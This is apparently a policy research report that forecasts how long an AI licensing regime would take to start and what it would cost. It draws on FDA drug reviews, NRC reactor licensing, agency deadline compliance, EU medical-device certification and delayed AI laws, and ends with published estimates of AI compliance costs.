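The FDA lost an unusual number of staff in 2025 through layoffs, retirements and resignations. The two centres that review drugs and biological products lost 940 people in the last quarter of fiscal 2025 and gained ten, according to agency figures reported by Endpoints News and summarised in the FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses*.

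Reviews did not slow down much at first. Endpoints found that reviewers met nearly all their deadlines for the 53 novel drugs that the FDA approved in 2025. Only two reviews took more than 12 months after the agency accepted the application, both because it had extended the deadline to assess new data. But RBC Capital Markets, an investment bank, calculated that 78% of approvals in the second half of 2025 were on time, compared with 85–90% in the past. RBC also counted approvals for new uses and other changes to existing drugs, which may partly explain its worse result.

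The FDA's preliminary figures for fiscal 2025 show it meeting eight of its ten review goals. The agency blames high attrition for the two misses, but both were in very small categories. Of the reviews it had finished, one of seven priority reviews of drugs without a new active ingredient was late, as was one of six reviews of resubmitted applications for new uses. The FDA also missed two goals for fiscal 2023, before the staff losses, according to its *Performance Report to Congress, Prescription Drug User Fee Act, FY 2024*. The drop from ten goals met to eight is therefore weak evidence of a slowdown.

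The figures also come too early to show the full effect. They stop on 30 September 2025, when the FDA had finished only 15 of the 91 standard applications it had received that year. Experienced staff had done much of the work on those 15 before leaving. The reviews most exposed to the staff losses were due in 2026, and the agency will cover them in its next performance report.

In November, Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency was still rebuilding its staff, and a lawyer who advises companies on FDA rules did not expect the shortage to end soon. Money was not the main obstacle, since the FDA finished fiscal 2025 with $414 million in unspent fees, up from $297 million a year earlier (FDA, *Financial Report to Congress, Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments, FY 2025*). Its drug centre had filled only one of four reviewer posts created to handle a growing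 workload.

Outsiders may also find it harder to learn why applications fail. *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026) reported in November that the agency seemed to have stopped publishing its complete response letters. Without these letters, researchers can count refusals but cannot easily tell whether a drug was flawed or its reviewers ran out of time.

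## Time and cost of nuclear licensing

In the United States, a company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build and run a commercial reactor. The NRC sets a schedule for each review, so researchers can divide the actual time by the planned time, which they could not do with the environmental data. The ratio differs greatly by period. One safety review that began in 2008 took more than three times as long as planned, while six recent reviews took about 20% less time than planned.

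### The main approvals and the hourly bill

In the older, two-step process for licensing a reactor, a company first gets a construction permit and later applies for an operating licence. A finished plant could therefore sit idle, with interest mounting, during the second review. Tyson Smith looked at 25 plants that applied in the early 1970s and got their operating licences in the late 1980s or early 1990s. They took 11.5 to 24.7 years to get from the first application to the operating licence, including construction.

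In 1989, the NRC added a route meant to settle safety questions before construction. The NRC's *New Reactor Licensing Process Lessons Learned Review* (2013) describes its main approvals:

- A *combined licence* lets a company build a plant and, subject to conditions, run it.
- A *design certification* approves a standard reactor design independently of any site. The NRC issues it as a regulation, so a rulemaking has to follow the safety review.
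- An *early site permit* approves a location for a nuclear plant.

Developers of new kinds of reactor have recently gone back to the two-step route, so they still need an operating licence after getting a construction permit, whereas a combined licence covers both steps. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), the NRC finished the rule for a third route in March 2026, so there is no record of outcomes yet.

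Applicants pay for the review by the hour. The full rate in the NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* is $318, but since October 2025 developers of advanced reactors have paid $148 for some of the work. The American Nuclear Society's *Clinch River construction permit recommendation follows safety evaluation* reports that the NRC projected about 16,500 staff hours for the construction permit at Clinch River, a small reactor planned in Tennessee. The same hours would cost $5.2 million at the full rate and $2.4 million at the reduced rate.

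### A licence that took nine years

In December 2007, Duke Energy applied for combined licences for two reactors at its William States Lee site in South Carolina. It chose the Westinghouse AP1000, which the NRC had certified in 2006 but was about to review again because Westinghouse wanted to change it. The NRC accepted Duke's application in February 2008. A month later, NRC staff presented a draft schedule, which Starefos and Tello (2008), in *Duke Energy Lee Combined License Schedule Discussion*, set out:

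| Milestone | Draft schedule | Actual date | Months after acceptance, planned | Months after acceptance, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final safety report | October 2010 | August 2016 | 32 | 101 |
| Decision on the licences | May 2011 | December 2016 | 39 | 106 |

The safety review took 3.2 times as long as planned, even though the NRC had built in a "management reserve" by giving the public later dates than it used internally. However, the draft schedule did not yet allow for several problems that staff already knew about, including the need to approve the changes to the AP1000 reactor design before licensing the Lee plant.

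By 2013, the expected date of the safety report for Duke's Lee reactors had slipped to November 2012 and then to December 2015. World Nuclear News' *Three-year delay in Lee licensing* attributes the delay to both Duke and the NRC. Duke had decided to move both reactors by 66 feet, so the NRC had to redo some of its work. Duke also needed until January 2014 to supply earthquake data that the NRC had requested after the Fukushima accident. The NRC was short of money and staff. A court had also struck down its rule on storing nuclear waste, and it could not issue any new reactor licences until it had replaced the rule. The NRC published the final environmental impact statement in December 2013, so environmental review did not hold up the licences at the end.

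Duke's lawyer Heather Shirley Smith (2017) reported that by the end of 2016 the company had spent $27.7 million preparing the application and $124.9 million on the review, including NRC fees and Duke's own staff and lawyers. A forecast that counted only the application budget would have missed most of the cost of licensing. Duke spent 57% of the review money after the start of 2011, the year in which the draft schedule had the review ending. The whole project had cost $519.9 million, including $212 million for financing.

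Eight months after receiving the licences, Duke Energy (2017) asked state regulators to let it cancel the project, because Westinghouse had gone bankrupt. Duke had never committed to building the plant and had applied mainly to keep the option open, so much of the nine-year wait may have cost it little beyond the fees and interest.

### Other reviews from the same period

The NRC completed eight combined licence reviews from that wave of applications. The median time from application to licence was about 100 months, based mostly on dates in *New Nuclear Plant Status*, a list kept by the industry's trade group, the Nuclear Energy Institute. The fastest reviews were for Vogtle in Georgia, at about three and a half years, and V.C. Summer in South Carolina, at four. Companies had applied for licences at 18 sites by September 2009, and the median excludes the ten applications that did not lead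 to a licence in this period.

Finan (2025), in *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency*, argues that the licences that took six to nine years are weak evidence of how fast the NRC could have been, because the applicants had slowed down for business reasons. This is a fair point about the agency's performance, but it matters less for forecasting when a licence will arrive, because future applicants will change their minds too. Licensing for Vogtle, where construction did go ahead, still took 1.4 to 1.75 times the estimated two to two and a half years, mainly because of delays to the AP1000 design.

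Design certifications were just as hard to predict. In 2001, the NRC estimated that they would take 42 to 60 months. The original AP1000 certification took 46 months, partly because the design was similar to an earlier Westinghouse one. The ESBWR, a General Electric-Hitachi design, took 109 months. The NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Application Reviews* lists several reasons for the delay, including late design changes and new guidance that the agency issued during the review. The NRC had also moved the project to a new office, with new reviewers.

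The same report describes the NRC's 2007 scheduling template as a "best case". It assumed that applicants would answer questions within 30 days, that specialists would always be available, and that no budget or legal problem would interfere. This is a clear example of the inside view. The NRC later raised the time allowed for the safety review of a large reactor design from 30 months to 42, an uplift of 40%.

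Reviews also became more expensive. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Recommendations for Enhancing the Safety Focus of New Reactor Regulatory Reviews* (2018) compares the NRC's charges for seven designs:

| Design | Years under review | NRC charges, in 2017 dollars | Questions from NRC staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABWR | 9.6 | $32.1 million | 2,317 |
| System 80+ | 8.2 | $24.1 million | 532 |
| AP600 | 7.5 | $41.0 million | 5,005 |
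| AP1000, with its amendment | 8.4 | $55.4 million | 7,022 |
| ESBWR | 9.1 | $78.4 million | 7,345 |
| U.S. EPR | 7.2, then suspended | $90.6 million | 8,055 |
| US-APWR | Unfinished | $94.8 million | 9,044 |

The institute says costs rose more than fourfold, although the largest ratio in its figures is 3.9. It treats cost as a measure of staff time, which is right only if the hourly rate rose no faster than inflation. Completed reviews were not getting longer, so the NRC seems to have been putting more work into each year of review. Some of the increase may reflect harder designs or weaker applications. But the cost of early site permits also tripled between 2009 and 2016, while their process hardly changed. The institute represents the companies that pay for these reviews, and its figures come from the NRC.

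In its 2013 review, the NRC blamed poor applications for many of the delays. It had accepted some with so many gaps that it could not set a schedule for them. It did this to get started on the first wave, and later concluded that the decision had prolonged the reviews.

### NuScale's first design

The American company NuScale designed a small reactor cooled by natural circulation instead of pumps. The company applied for a design certification on December 31, 2016. The NRC accepted the application in March 2017 with a 42-month schedule and published its final safety report on time, in August 2020.

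Preparing for that review was a much larger job. According to World Nuclear News' *NuScale SMR receives US design certification approval*, NuScale said it had spent more than $500 million and 2 million labour hours developing the information for its application. The application ran to 12,000 pages, and the company gave NRC auditors another 2 million pages of supporting material. Much of this work, as with drug trials, would have been necessary even without a regulator.

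The fees were smaller but still higher than expected, even though the review was on time. In 2018, NuScale expected to pay the NRC $55–65 million for the review and rulemaking, on top of $12 million for eight years of discussions before it applied. The Nuclear Energy Institute says the NRC had originally forecast $40 million, which would put the review 38–63% over. The NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) says staff gave NuScale no resource estimate at the start and exceeded their internal estimates before setting new ones for the final phases.

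The NRC published the rule certifying NuScale's design in January 2023, about 29 months after the safety report. It had planned on eight months for the same rulemaking step for another design, the Korean APR1400. NuScale waited just over six years from application to certification, compared with the 42 months in the schedule. By the time the safety report appeared, the company had already told the NRC that it planned to seek approval for a more powerful version.

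### Six reviews that finished early

The NRC's table of recent reviews looks very different from the record of the late 2000s. The last column below adds the ratio of actual to planned months:

| Review | Planned months | Actual months | Resources used, compared with estimate | Actual ÷ planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos Hermes 1, construction permit | 21 | 18 | 6% under | 0.86 |
| Kairos Hermes 2, construction permit | 14 | 10 | 43% under | 0.71 |
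| Abilene Christian University research reactor, construction permit | 22 | 21 | 13% under | 0.95 |
| Columbia-class submarine propulsion plant, safety review | 14 | 10 | 29% under | 0.71 |
| NuScale US460, design approval | 24 | 22 | 8% under | 0.92 |
| TerraPower Kemmerer 1, construction permit | 27 | 18 | 11% under | 0.67 |

The average review took 80% of its scheduled time and used 18% less staff time and money than the NRC had estimated. A forecaster who took these figures at face value would apply a negative uplift, cutting a 20-month schedule to 16 months.

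The actual months in the table end with the final safety evaluation, but an applicant cannot build until the Commission itself has decided. For Kemmerer, TerraPower's planned sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming, the safety evaluation took 18 months, but the company waited for its construction permit about 22 months from acceptance of the application and 24 from submission. The NRC accepted the application in May 2024 and aimed to finish by August 2026. In July 2025, it moved the target to the end of 2025. It approved the permit on 4 March 2026, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves TerraPower construction permit* (2026), about five months ahead of the first schedule and two months behind the revised one.

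The table also includes different kinds of reviews. Only the Kemmerer permit is for a commercial power plant. Abilene Christian's reactor produces one megawatt of heat. Hermes 2 shares most of its design with Hermes 1, so the NRC could reuse earlier work. The submarine review was not a licensing decision.

The table, which the NRC published on a page about its own improvements, omits other cases. It has no row for NuScale's first design, and including it would raise the average ratio to about 0.83. It also leaves out Oklo's March 2020 application for a combined licence for its Aurora reactor. The NRC lists that application as denied.

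The actual months also exclude the work that applicants did before applying. TerraPower spent years in discussions with the NRC before it applied, and NuScale spent eight years.

### Were the schedules padded?

If each schedule had an even chance of being too long or too short, all six reviews would finish early only about one time in 64. The NRC therefore probably set schedules that were too long, at least for the cases it chose to list.

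The NRC cut its schedule for Kemmerer from 27 months to 19, mainly by having managers, environmental staff and its outside safety advisers do their reviews at the same time instead of one after another. According to Finan, this reduced the final stage from nine months to four, which suggests that the first schedule contained a lot of waiting. Even so, the first schedules for the permits in the table, at 14 to 27 months, were all shorter than the 36 months that the NRC's earlier milestones allowed for a construction permit.

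The NRC has since told staff to cut at least 15% from new estimates of duration and resources. If the past reviews finished early only because the estimates were too long, this cut would raise the average ratio from 0.80 to about 0.95. A forecaster who took another 20% off a new schedule would then count much of the same improvement twice.

Results under the shorter schedules are mixed so far. NRC staff planned to finish the Clinch River safety evaluation in 17 months and took about 11. They finished the evaluation for Long Mott, a plant Dow may build in Texas, close to its schedule of about 18 months.

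A forecaster applying this record to a licensing law for AI models has to choose between a ratio of about three and one of 0.8. A new AI agency would probably be more like the NRC of 2008, which was using a process for the first time, rewriting its guidance and accepting incomplete applications, and which took years to become faster. But Lee is a single case chosen partly because it went badly, and neither period has enough comparable cases to calculate a reliable uplift. The nuclear record is therefore better evidence that a new agency's first schedules can be badly wrong than of how large the errors will be.

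### The 12- and 18-month limits

On 23 May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to set fixed deadlines for licensing decisions (Executive Order 14300). The deadlines can be no more than 18 months for a final decision on a new reactor and no more than a year for a final decision on keeping an existing reactor running. Both periods start with the "first required step in the regulatory process".

The NRC changed its milestones to 18 and 12 months on the same day, but it measures them differently, from when it accepts an application to the final safety evaluation. It has left the binding deadlines for final decisions to a later rulemaking.

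The three commercial construction permits issued in 2026 took the following times:

| Project | Months from submission to permit | Months from acceptance to permit |
|---|---|---|
| Kemmerer | 24 | 22 |
| Clinch River | 16 | 14 |
| Long Mott | 19 | 18 |

TerraPower had applied more than a year before the order. World Nuclear News' *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US* (2026) reports that the NRC said it had finished four months early for Clinch River. Long Mott met the NRC's 18-month schedule, as the agency's chairman said in World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). Long Mott would have missed an 18-month limit counted from submission.

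These results are fast by earlier standards. In 2025, Utility Dive used the NRC's generic schedule to estimate that the Clinch River review could run into 2028. But it is unclear how much of the speed is due to the order. The NRC issued both Hermes permits before the order, also ahead of schedule, and the head of X-energy, which designed the Long Mott reactor, credited reforms by Congress over six years. Clinch River also had the unusual advantages of an existing early site permit and a Canadian review of the same design that the NRC could draw on.

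The NRC has also set fixed caps on its review fees, starting with its fee rule for fiscal 2026. Under hourly billing, applicants pay more when a review is slow, so a cap shifts some of that risk to the agency. Guidance from August 2026 gives examples of what counts as failure by the applicant, so companies probably cannot rely on the cap if they cause the delay themselves. It is too early to tell how often the caps will matter.

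All three projects still need operating licences. The current milestone for that review is another 18 months, and no large plant has gone through both the permit and licence reviews at the new pace. A faster permit also helps less if the owner is not ready to build. The Tennessee Valley Authority has not announced a construction date for Clinch River, and Dow has not decided whether to build Long Mott. TerraPower, by contrast, planned to start construction within weeks of getting its permit.

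### Speed and safety

Supporters of faster reviews argue that much of the old process did little for safety. Finan says that reviewing several issues in parallel doesn't change the substance of the review. She also cites an Idaho National Laboratory study which found that mandatory hearings, held even when nobody objected to a project, typically delayed licences by about six months with little benefit. The Nuclear Energy Institute gives examples of NRC staff asking for details irrelevant to safety decisions, or reopening questions the agency had already settled.

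NuScale's first review supports a more cautious view. When the company applied, it had not finished testing a valve in the emergency cooling system, and the tests led to numerous design changes. The review also considered whether boron moving around inside the reactor after an accident could let the nuclear reaction restart. NRC staff tracked 29 especially difficult issues and still finished within 42 months. Under an 18-month limit, the agency would have had to reject the application, find a way to extend the review, or approve the design with questions still open. A limit might also encourage companies to finish more of the design before applying, which would improve safety reviews but lengthen preparation.

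A construction permit makes it easier to leave questions open, because the reactor cannot run until the NRC has reviewed it again. At Clinch River, the NRC's independent advisory committee supported the permit but listed matters that needed more attention, including tests to confirm that the cooling water circulates steadily during startup and at low power. Deferring these questions does not expose anyone to radiation before the reactor runs. But if a serious problem turns up after the plant has been built, fixing it could cost far more than a few extra months of review. The NRC created the combined licence partly to avoid this.

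There is no direct evidence yet on whether the shorter reviews miss more problems. The FDA approves enough drugs for researchers to study the effect of its deadlines, but the NRC has issued only three commercial construction permits under its new approach, and none of those reactors is running.

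## How long new regimes take to begin working

Most of the drug and nuclear records describe agencies that already had staff and procedures. An agency enforcing a new AI law may start with neither, so the time from the law's passage to its first completed audit needs a separate forecast. Officials must write regulations and approve assessors, who must then finish the first audits. Each step depends at least partly on the one before, so late regulations delay the later ones.

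### How often US agencies meet their deadlines

Congress often sets deadlines for agencies to issue regulations. Atherley (2015), in *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines*, found usable records for 2,684 of these deadlines from 1995 to 2014. Agencies met 47.4% of them. They met 46.0% of the 1,892 deadlines for actions that a new law had directly ordered, which is the subset closest to the FRONTIER Act.

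The share of deadlines that agencies meet varies widely by year and agency. Agencies met more than 70% of the deadlines that fell in 2000, but less than 35% in 2011, when many deadlines from the Affordable Care Act and the Dodd-Frank financial reforms arrived together. The Commerce Department, which would carry out the FRONTIER Act, met between 52% and 66% of its deadlines in each presidential term from 1996 to 2012. That is better than average, but those deadlines were handled by established offices, and the Act would give the work to a new one.

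These figures probably overstate how promptly agencies acted. Atherley counted an interim final rule, a temporary rule that an agency can issue without first taking comments, as meeting the deadline. Where an agency recorded only the month of its action, Atherley assumed the first day of that month.

When agencies miss a deadline for finishing a rule, they tend to miss it by a long time. Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, cites research by Gersen and O'Connell in which agencies finished rules an average of 386 days after the deadline, or 508 days for rules that the government classed as significant. Both averages leave out rules that agencies had not yet finished, so they understate the delay. Atherley cites estimates that agencies take 500 to 600 days to turn a proposed rule into a final one, not counting the time spent writing the proposal.

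The choice of reference class matters here too. The EPA had the best record of the ten agencies with the most deadlines in Atherley's data, at 64.5%. But Wu also cites a GAO review of the Clean Air Act, which found that the EPA missed the deadline for 256 of 338 required actions, or 76%.

Agencies meet court-ordered deadlines more often than those set by Congress. In Atherley's data, they met nearly 80% of about 600 court-ordered deadlines. In 1993, a union and an advocacy group asked OSHA to limit workers' exposure to hexavalent chromium, a toxic industrial chemical. OSHA made little progress for nearly a decade, until a court ordered it to proceed. OSHA then agreed on a timetable with the plaintiffs and met both deadlines, finishing in 2006.

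The 80% rate overstates how much a lawsuit could help a new law. An agency that helps write its timetable can choose one it expects to meet. Most of the court deadlines also fell on two agencies with long experience of such cases. Finally, someone must have the legal right to sue, which is often hard to show when an agency has merely failed to act.

### The Dodd-Frank rules

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, after the financial crisis. It required about 400 regulations, many of them within a year. A law firm followed their progress in Davis Polk's *Dodd-Frank Two-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2012), *Dodd-Frank Three-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2013), *Dodd-Frank Four-Year Anniversary Progress Report* (2014) and *Dodd-Frank Progress Report* (2016):

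| Years after passage | Deadlines passed | Of these, rule finished | All required rules finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 221 | 85 (38%) | 123 of 398 (31%) |
| 3 | 279 | 107 (38%) | 158 of 398 (40%) |
| 4 | 280 | 153 (55%) | 208 of 398 (52%) |
| 6 | 271 | 210 (77%) | 274 of 390 (70%) |

The third column does not show how many rules were on time, because the firm called a deadline missed if the rule was still unfinished on the date of the report (InvestmentNews, *Missed Dodd-Frank deadlines pile up on eve of anniversary*, 2011). A rule finished two years late therefore moved from "missed" to "met". Between the third and fourth anniversaries, only one more deadline passed but the number of finished rules rose by 46, so at least 45 of those were late. Agencies therefore met at most about 39% of the 280 deadlines on time.

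The last column is more useful for forecasting because it shows how long the rules took, regardless of their deadlines. Agencies needed almost four years to finish half of them. A congressional tracker that Wu cites has a lower count than the law firm's, with only 224 rules listed as written by May 2023, so its definition of a rule must differ.

Delays under Dodd-Frank were probably longer than a small law would face, because the same staff had to work on hundreds of rules. The FRONTIER Act requires three sets of regulations. However, most of the financial regulators existed before 2010 and already knew the firms they supervised, which probably shortened the delays.

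### A reporting law still waiting for its rule

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 is a closer comparison in subject. It will require companies in sectors such as energy to report ransom payments within 24 hours and serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, the same limit the FRONTIER Act sets for AI incidents. The reports will go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which has to write the detailed rule.

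Congress gave CISA about three and a half years to finalize its cyber incident reporting rule. The agency published a proposal in April 2024 but missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). In July 2026, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (SC Media, 2026) reported a new September target and attributed part of the delay to a shutdown of CISA's parent department. CISA missed that target as well. It sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October, and the review was still open on 10 November.

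By then, the rule was about 13 months late, slightly longer than the average delay in Gersen and O'Connell's data, and CISA had still not finished it. Reporting remains voluntary for most organisations in the meantime.

Part of the difficulty is deciding whom the law covers. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, by the law firm Wiley, lists which organisations and incidents the rule should cover among the issues that companies could still raise in October 2026. CISA had not released the text of its final draft. Until it does, nobody can estimate the rule's total cost with much confidence, because the number of reports depends on that scope.

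The FRONTIER Act avoids some of this trouble by putting its computing and revenue thresholds in the statute. But officials must still define which changes to a model are large enough to trigger new duties, and their definition would matter a lot to a developer that updates its models every few weeks.

### The EU's medical-device assessors

Nobody has yet licensed an IVO, but the EU has had private organizations, called notified bodies, certifying medical devices since the 1990s. After a scandal in which the French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone that its notified body had not approved, the EU adopted the Medical Device Regulation in 2017. It tightened the requirements for clinical evidence and made notified bodies requalify under stricter rules. A companion law covers laboratory tests, such as HIV tests.

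The European Commission's *Targeted evaluation* (2025) of both laws compares the results with what the EU had expected. The EU expected the laws to make certification more consistent, simplify administration and keep a broad range of devices on sale, but also to increase the burden on most of those involved. Its formal impact assessment dated from 2012 and covered versions that differed significantly from the laws that passed, so it is a poor guide to how well the EU could forecast the effects of the final rules.

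The timetable is easier to check:

| Milestone | Plan in 2017 | Position in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation applies to medical devices | May 2020 | Applied from May 2021 |
| Older high-risk devices need new certificates | May 2024 | December 2027 |
| Older medium-risk devices need new certificates | May 2024 | December 2028 |
| EU device database fully in use | 2022–2024 | Four of six parts mandatory from May 2026 |

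The changeover for medium-risk devices will take about 11 and a half years, 1.65 times the planned seven, unless the EU extends it again. The EU has also extended the changeover for laboratory tests twice, to dates between December 2027 and December 2029.

The pandemic caused the first one-year postponement and disrupted audits and clinical studies for longer. The Commission also attributes the delays to a shortage of notified bodies, the difficulty of meeting the new requirements and slow coordination between governments.

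#### Approving the assessors

A notified body had to pass an assessment by its national authority and a joint team of EU and national experts. The process took an average of 1,041 days for medical devices and 1,166 days for laboratory tests. The medical device regulation was originally due to apply three years (1,096 days) after it entered into force, so a body that applied on the first day and took the average time would have qualified less than two months before manufacturers needed it.

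Of the 51 notified bodies that had qualified to assess medical devices by October 2025, 45 had already done the same job under the old rules. The longest step was the on-site checks of the plans to correct problems the experts had found, which took national authorities and notified bodies a median of 245 days. Most of the problems concerned the bodies' procedures and resources.

The Commission says approval has become faster, and reports that the latest body to apply and qualify took 745 days. Part of that improvement may not be real, because a body that applied recently can appear in the figures only if it qualified quickly. Survival analysis would also include applications that are still open, of which there were 12 for medical devices in October 2025.

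#### Certifying the devices

A shortage of assessors is worst at the start. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) reports that notified bodies issued 278 medical-device certificates between February and September 2021, or about 40 a month. Between February and June 2025, they issued 2,654, or more than 660 a month. A forecast of the regime's later capacity based on its first year would have been too low by a factor of more than 16.

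Demand still exceeded supply for years. By June 2025, the bodies had received 32,920 applications and issued 14,831 certificates. The difference is only a rough measure of the backlog, because one application can lead to several certificates and about a fifth of the applications were for changes to existing ones. But 22 of the 50 bodies said that fewer than a quarter of their clients with old certificates had moved all the devices they intended to keep, and none said that every client had.

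Capacity is no longer the main complaint about medical devices, and 47 of the 50 bodies were accepting new clients. Certification remains slow all the same. The bodies estimated how long a new certificate took after they had signed a contract with the manufacturer:

| Usual time to a new certificate | Quality system only | Quality system and product |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months or less | 31% of bodies | 0% |
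| 13–18 months | 62% | 62% |
| More than 18 months | 7% | 38% |

The percentages are shares of notified bodies rather than certificates, so a large body counts the same as a small one. The times run from the signed contract, so they exclude the wait between application and contract. That wait was longer than two months in 38% of cases and longer than six months in about one in 18.

#### Incomplete applications

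Manufacturers caused much of the delay. The notified bodies estimated, on average, that manufacturers spent 56% of the time between contract and certificate revising their documents. The bodies have a motive to blame their clients, but the European Commission also concluded that the time was split almost evenly between the two.

Only 19 of the 50 bodies said that most submissions contained all the required documents. In a separate survey for the Commission, 71% of notified bodies said that more than half of the clinical evidence reports they received were incomplete or inaccurate. Manufacturers complained that definitions were unclear and that notified bodies and national authorities interpreted the same requirement differently. The EU had issued more than 100 guidance documents, but only about 40% of respondents to a public consultation thought the guidance made the law clearer.

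Late submissions also disrupt the schedule for other applicants. In the Austrian National Public Health Institute's survey, 44 of the 50 bodies said that manufacturers asked to postpone handing over technical documents, and 41 of those said this affected their planning. If a body reserves reviewers for a file that does not arrive, it may struggle to find other work for them at short notice.

The bodies refused fewer than 4% of applications, so an incomplete file usually led to more rounds of questions instead of a rejection. The same happened at the NRC when it accepted weak reactor applications in 2007 and 2008. Early applicants under an AI law would also be writing types of documents that no assessor had judged before.

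#### What it cost

A clinical evaluation reviews the evidence that a medical device is safe and works. Manufacturers told the European Commission that these evaluations cost an average of about €28,000 for reusable surgical instruments and €250,000 for the highest-risk devices. These figures exclude new clinical studies, which tend to cost more. The equivalent evaluation for laboratory tests cost about €23,000 to €70,000.

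The Commission found that uneven application of the rules had increased costs and delays, disproportionately for small and medium-sized firms. Some manufacturers withdrew products, especially low-earning devices for rare conditions. Fewer than 20% of respondents to the public consultation agreed that the administrative costs were acceptable and would fall, though people with complaints are more likely to answer such a consultation. The Commission did not calculate a cost-benefit ratio.

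The Commission also concluded that the regime had largely achieved its aims for monitoring devices already on sale. Reports of serious incidents rose by more than 20% between 2022 and 2024. This could reflect more harm, but the Commission attributes at least some of the rise to better detection. It still judged the regime's problems serious enough to start its evaluation in 2024, three years before the legal deadline, and in December 2025 it proposed simplifying both laws.

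### AI laws that lawmakers postponed

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring software, were to begin two years later, and those for AI in regulated products a year after that. The EU has postponed these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. The wait for the listed uses has grown from 24 months to 40, or 1.67 times the plan, and the wait for products from 36 months to 48.

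One reason was that the technical standards were late. The AI Act sets broad requirements, for example that a system must be accurate and robust, and leaves Europe's standards organisations to specify how a company can show this. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission had asked for the standards by April 2025, but the organisations missed that deadline. Companies could have complied without them, but each would have had to interpret the requirements itself and hope that regulators agreed.

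Notified bodies could become the next constraint for AI products that need outside certification. If bodies that had certified medical devices for years needed almost three years to requalify, a two- or three-year start-up period for AI assessors leaves little time for delays.

Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in May 2024, with a start date of February 2026. The legislature postponed it to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law due to start in January 2027. Businesses and the governor had objected to the duties the original law imposed, and the postponement gave opponents time to change them. A forecast of when a law will begin should therefore include the probability that it never begins in its original form.

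A law is most likely to be postponed when it has a fixed start date and the people who must carry it out are not ready. The Massachusetts Senate's proposal has a fixed start date. The FRONTIER Act instead ties the IVO requirement to the first licence, so a shortage of assessors would delay the requirement without any vote in Congress. Developers would be less likely to face a duty they could not meet, but the public could wait years for the assessments.

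### The FRONTIER Act's 180 days

The Under Secretary's three sets of regulations would all be due on the same day. Agencies have historically met the deadline for 46% of direct orders from Congress. If each set had that chance of being on time, and the three were independent, the chance of meeting all three deadlines would be about 10%. They would not be independent, because the same office would write them all. If they were always on time or late together, the chance would be 46%.

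The true chance is probably towards the low end of that range or below it, because 180 days is short. Suppose that appointing the Under Secretary and hiring the first staff takes 60 days, the public gets 60 days to comment, and the White House spends 30 days reviewing each of the two drafts. Those steps alone would take all 180 days, leaving no time for drafting or for reading the comments. CISA had about seven times as long for one rule, and it already existed when Congress gave it the task.

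The office's limited resources make the deadline harder to meet. The bill creates the post of Under Secretary in one line of its definitions. It authorises no spending for the office, gives it no special power to hire experts, and lets it charge only limited fees. An earlier draft gave most of these duties to the director of CAISI, the Commerce Department body that already tests AI models. That draft authorised $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029 and would have allowed higher salaries for technical specialists.

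Critics of the change expect the office to be unprepared and underpowered. The FDA's history supports their concern, since its 180-day review limit had little effect until fees paid for more reviewers. Congress could fix this by adding money and hiring powers to the bill before passing it, or by funding the office in a later budget, and the Commerce Department could lend it staff. The Secretary of Commerce could also save time by appointing the Under Secretary without waiting for a Senate vote.

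An interim final rule is the most plausible way to meet the deadline. The office could put temporary regulations into force first and take comments afterwards, if it could justify the shortcut in court. Developers and IVOs would then have to begin work under rules that might change, so some would have to redo that work.

If the regulations were late by the average in Gersen and O'Connell's data, they would appear about 19 months after enactment, or 23 months using the average for significant rules. Developers would still owe their safety frameworks and first audits after a year, so they would have to prepare them before officials had set the minimum content. The IVO requirement begins a year after the first suitable licence, so it would start 31 to 35 months after enactment even if the office issued that licence on the same day as the regulations.

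A same-day licence is unlikely, but the EU's average of 1,041 days is too pessimistic because the clock starts when the first applicant is licensed, and a single US office would not have to coordinate with national authorities. The British company BSI was the first body to qualify under the Medical Device Regulation, in January 2019, about 20 months after the law entered into force. BSI benefited from having certified devices under the old rules, whereas the first IVO would have to propose its methods to officials who had never approved any.

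## Published cost estimates for AI rules

Published estimates of what AI rules will cost range from less than 0.1% of the investment in a model to 17% of all spending on AI. Most use the same basic calculation. They differ mainly in how much AI the estimators assumed the rules would cover and what they compared the cost with.

### The standard cost model

The *standard cost model* comes from the Netherlands, and almost every EU country now uses some version of it to estimate the burden of new rules. It is essentially the calculation that US agencies use for paperwork:

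annual cost = firms × tasks per firm × hours per task × hourly wage

Cost estimates include purchases such as outside tests and exclude work that firms would have done without the rule, which estimators call business as usual.

Errors in the inputs multiply, so if each of the four is 20% too low, the estimate will be 41% of the true cost. As with US paperwork, estimators seldom measure the hours. In the German version of the model, they label each activity easy, moderate or complex and look up the minutes in a standard table. The formula also has no term for delay.

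### The EU's 2021 study

The most influential estimate comes from *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* by Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), which the European Commission paid for. They used the German version of the Standard Cost Model to estimate the cost of five requirements then planned for high-risk systems. They calculated costs per €170,000 of AI development, roughly the cost of one custom-built system.

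| Requirement | Yearly cost per unit |
|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 |
| Documents and record-keeping | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 |
| Total | €29,277 |

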